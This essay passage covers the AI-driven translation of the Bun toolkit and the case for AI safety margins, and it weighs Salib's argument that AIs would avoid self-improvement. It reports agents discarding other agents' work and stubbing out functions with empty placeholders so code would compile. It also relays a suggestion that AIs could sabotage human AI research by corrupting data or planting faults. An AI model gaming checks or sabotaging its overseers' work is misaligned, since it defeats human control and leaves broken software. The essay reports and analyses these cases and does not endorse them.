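| Automated tests with generated inputs, after the merge | Faults that led to about 15 proposed fixes |

The reviewers were copies of the same model as the writer, so they could miss the same errors. To make them more independent, Sumner showed them only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and told them to assume the code was wrong. The existing tests were a stronger check. They were written in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so they worked on both the old and new versions. The Linux suite had more than 60,000 tests, and Sumner reports that nobody deleted or skipped any.

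Minutes into the main run, some agents also used commands that set aside or discarded other agents' unfinished work, so Sumner banned the commands. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, agents replaced some of the faulty functions with empty placeholders, which compiled but didn't do what the functions were meant to do. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours. In both cases he changed the process that produced the errors instead of correcting each one.

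By July 2026 the developers knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, about one per 28,000 lines of the original, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line checked a result and also did some necessary work. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust leaves this kind of check out of the finished product, so the finished product skipped the work even though the test version behaved correctly. Another fault was a temporary number left in the code, which lowered the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded that limit.

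More defects appeared after the release. Bun's notes for version 1.4.1, from September 2026, list at least 14 fixes for things that had worked before version 1.4.0. One fault made some network requests with short time limits end too early. The notes do not link these faults to the translation. Version 1.4 also contained many new features and, according to Bun's announcement, fixed more than 2,900 issues.

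The translation also helped stop one error from accumulating. In the old version, each run of Bun's packaging tool in the same process failed to release about 3 megabytes of memory. After 2,000 runs, the process was using 6,745 megabytes. In the new version, memory use levelled off at about 609 megabytes. Outsiders have confirmed parts of Sumner's account. Prisma, a database company, ran the same memory-leak test on both versions and put the new one into production. Willison (2026), a programmer, found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which runs on Bun.

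The project shows that many copies of a capable model can finish a very large job while keeping their errors under control. It is weaker evidence that such a system could do so alone, because Sumner watched the workflows for most of the 11 days and the most informative checks existed before Claude started. The old program also defined the right result for almost every input. A system that introduces a new technology has no old version to compare it with, and it usually can't stop its mistakes from affecting the world before every test passes.

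### Whether owners would pay for a safety margin

A safety margin is capacity that a system keeps in reserve or uses for checks instead of its main work. Suppose a company's AI system earns 100 a day at full capacity, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of an accident that does 50,000 of damage. If the company uses a fifth of the capacity for checks, the system earns 80 a day and the daily chance of an accident falls to 1 in 100,000.

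| | Cost of the checks per day | Average damage avoided per day |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected | 20 | 49.5 |
| The company, if it pays for all the damage | 20 | 49.5 |
| The company, if it pays for a fifth of the damage | 20 | 9.9 |

The checks are worth their cost to society, but a company that pays for only a fifth of the damage loses money on them. Competition makes this worse, because a rival without checks earns 25 per cent more and can use the money to cut its prices or expand. The rival also has a 69 per cent chance of going a year without an accident, so it may look better run for a long time.

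The main objection is that customers also pay for reliability. Bun's developers wanted to stop its crashes and leaks because users depended on it. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to translate Bun by hand, and says the team would never have done that. With Claude, the work cost about $165,000 at the model's public prices, so greater capability made a large investment in reliability affordable.

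This works best for failures that customers see often. A company loses business if a leak in its software crashes a server every week, but customers can't compare products on their risk of a once-in-a-thousand-years disaster until one happens. Companies can also use some of their new capacity for things other than reliability. Bun's developers released the new code together with many new features, each of which could introduce new faults.

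A well-informed owner has a stronger reason to fix errors early if they compound. An error that grows by 5 per cent a step is about 130 times larger after 100 steps. If the effort needed to remove it grows in proportion, fixing it immediately is much easier. But the owner has to know that the error exists and is growing, and expect to be the one who would have to fix it later.

### Whether an AI would choose to be cautious

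An AI that could decide how to use its own capacity might have reasons for caution that its owner lacks. Salib (2024), a law professor, makes such an argument about self-improvement in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. Many writers on AI risk expect a capable AI to improve itself, since greater ability helps with almost any goal. They also warn that an AI more powerful than people could endanger them if its goals differed from theirs. Salib replies that an improved AI would threaten the original for the same reason.

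In his example, an AI trained to make paper clips has come to value bending metal, because bending earned it rewards during training. It builds a more capable successor and trains it on the same reward. The successor discovers that casting clips in moulds is faster, and comes to value casting. It makes more clips, but by the first AI's values it wastes the world's metal. In a similar experiment, researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys in an environment where keys were scarce. When they moved it to one with more keys than chests, it went on collecting keys it could not use.

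Salib then argues that an AI would find it easiest to recognise the danger, harder to improve AI, and hardest to make sure that the improved version keeps the original's goals. Most people can understand the danger, few can advance the technology, and nobody has solved the last problem. An AI would therefore understand the danger before it could remove it, and would wait to improve itself. Salib predicts that progress would level off at roughly human ability, at least if the decision were left to the AI systems.

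His reasoning also applies to safety margins, though they are not his subject. A system that cares about its goals has a reason to devote capacity to preventing any error that would change those goals or destroy its ability to pursue them. The system would bear that loss itself, whereas an owner may be able to pass the losses from an accident on to others.

If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page from the website of a book on the dangers of superintelligence, takes the opposite view. It argues that AI systems able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with whatever they want. A small calculation shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose an AI expects to achieve 1 unit of its goal as it is. An improved version would achieve g units if it kept the goal and none if it did not, and the chance of losing the goal is p. Improvement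 is then the better gamble if

g × (1 − p) > 1

If the improved version would achieve ten times as much, the AI should take the gamble at any risk below 90 per cent. If it would achieve only 20 per cent more, the risk has to be below about 17 per cent. An AI may therefore recognise a danger and still have reason to go ahead. Waiting makes sense if the gain is small, or if the AI expects to reduce the risk soon and loses little in the meantime.

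An AI might hope to limit the risk by improving gradually and going back if its values changed. Salib replies that the changed version would not want to go back, because it would want to keep its new goals. This is a good objection if the new version controls the decision, but a weaker one if an unchanged older version or a person can still undo the change.

Some improvements also seem less risky than retraining, such as running an AI on faster hardware or having it make exact copies of itself. Salib accepts that faster hardware is fairly safe, but suspects that a much faster mind might develop new priorities. He is more doubtful about copies, because if an AI's goal is to bend as much metal as possible *itself*, every copy would compete with it.

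Competition is a problem for AI systems as well as companies. If most systems refused to improve, the few that cared least about preserving their goals could overtake the rest. Salib thinks AI systems might cooperate better than people do, because there would be few of them at first and they might be able to inspect one another's code, though he acknowledges they may not be able to understand it. He also suggests that they could stop people from building stronger systems by corrupting research data or planting faults in software, but this would itself be a loss of human control.

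At present, developers decide how AI systems improve. Claude rewrote the toolkit that Claude Code runs on because Sumner asked it to. The job did not change Claude's goals, so Claude had no reason to refuse in the way Salib describes, but it shows that an AI's owner can control how fast the AI improves. Salib accepts that people could make AI far more capable than humans even if the systems would rather wait.

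A system's caution also protects only what the system values. The water system might use half its capacity to prevent interruptions to the crops' supply, and it would still drain the river.
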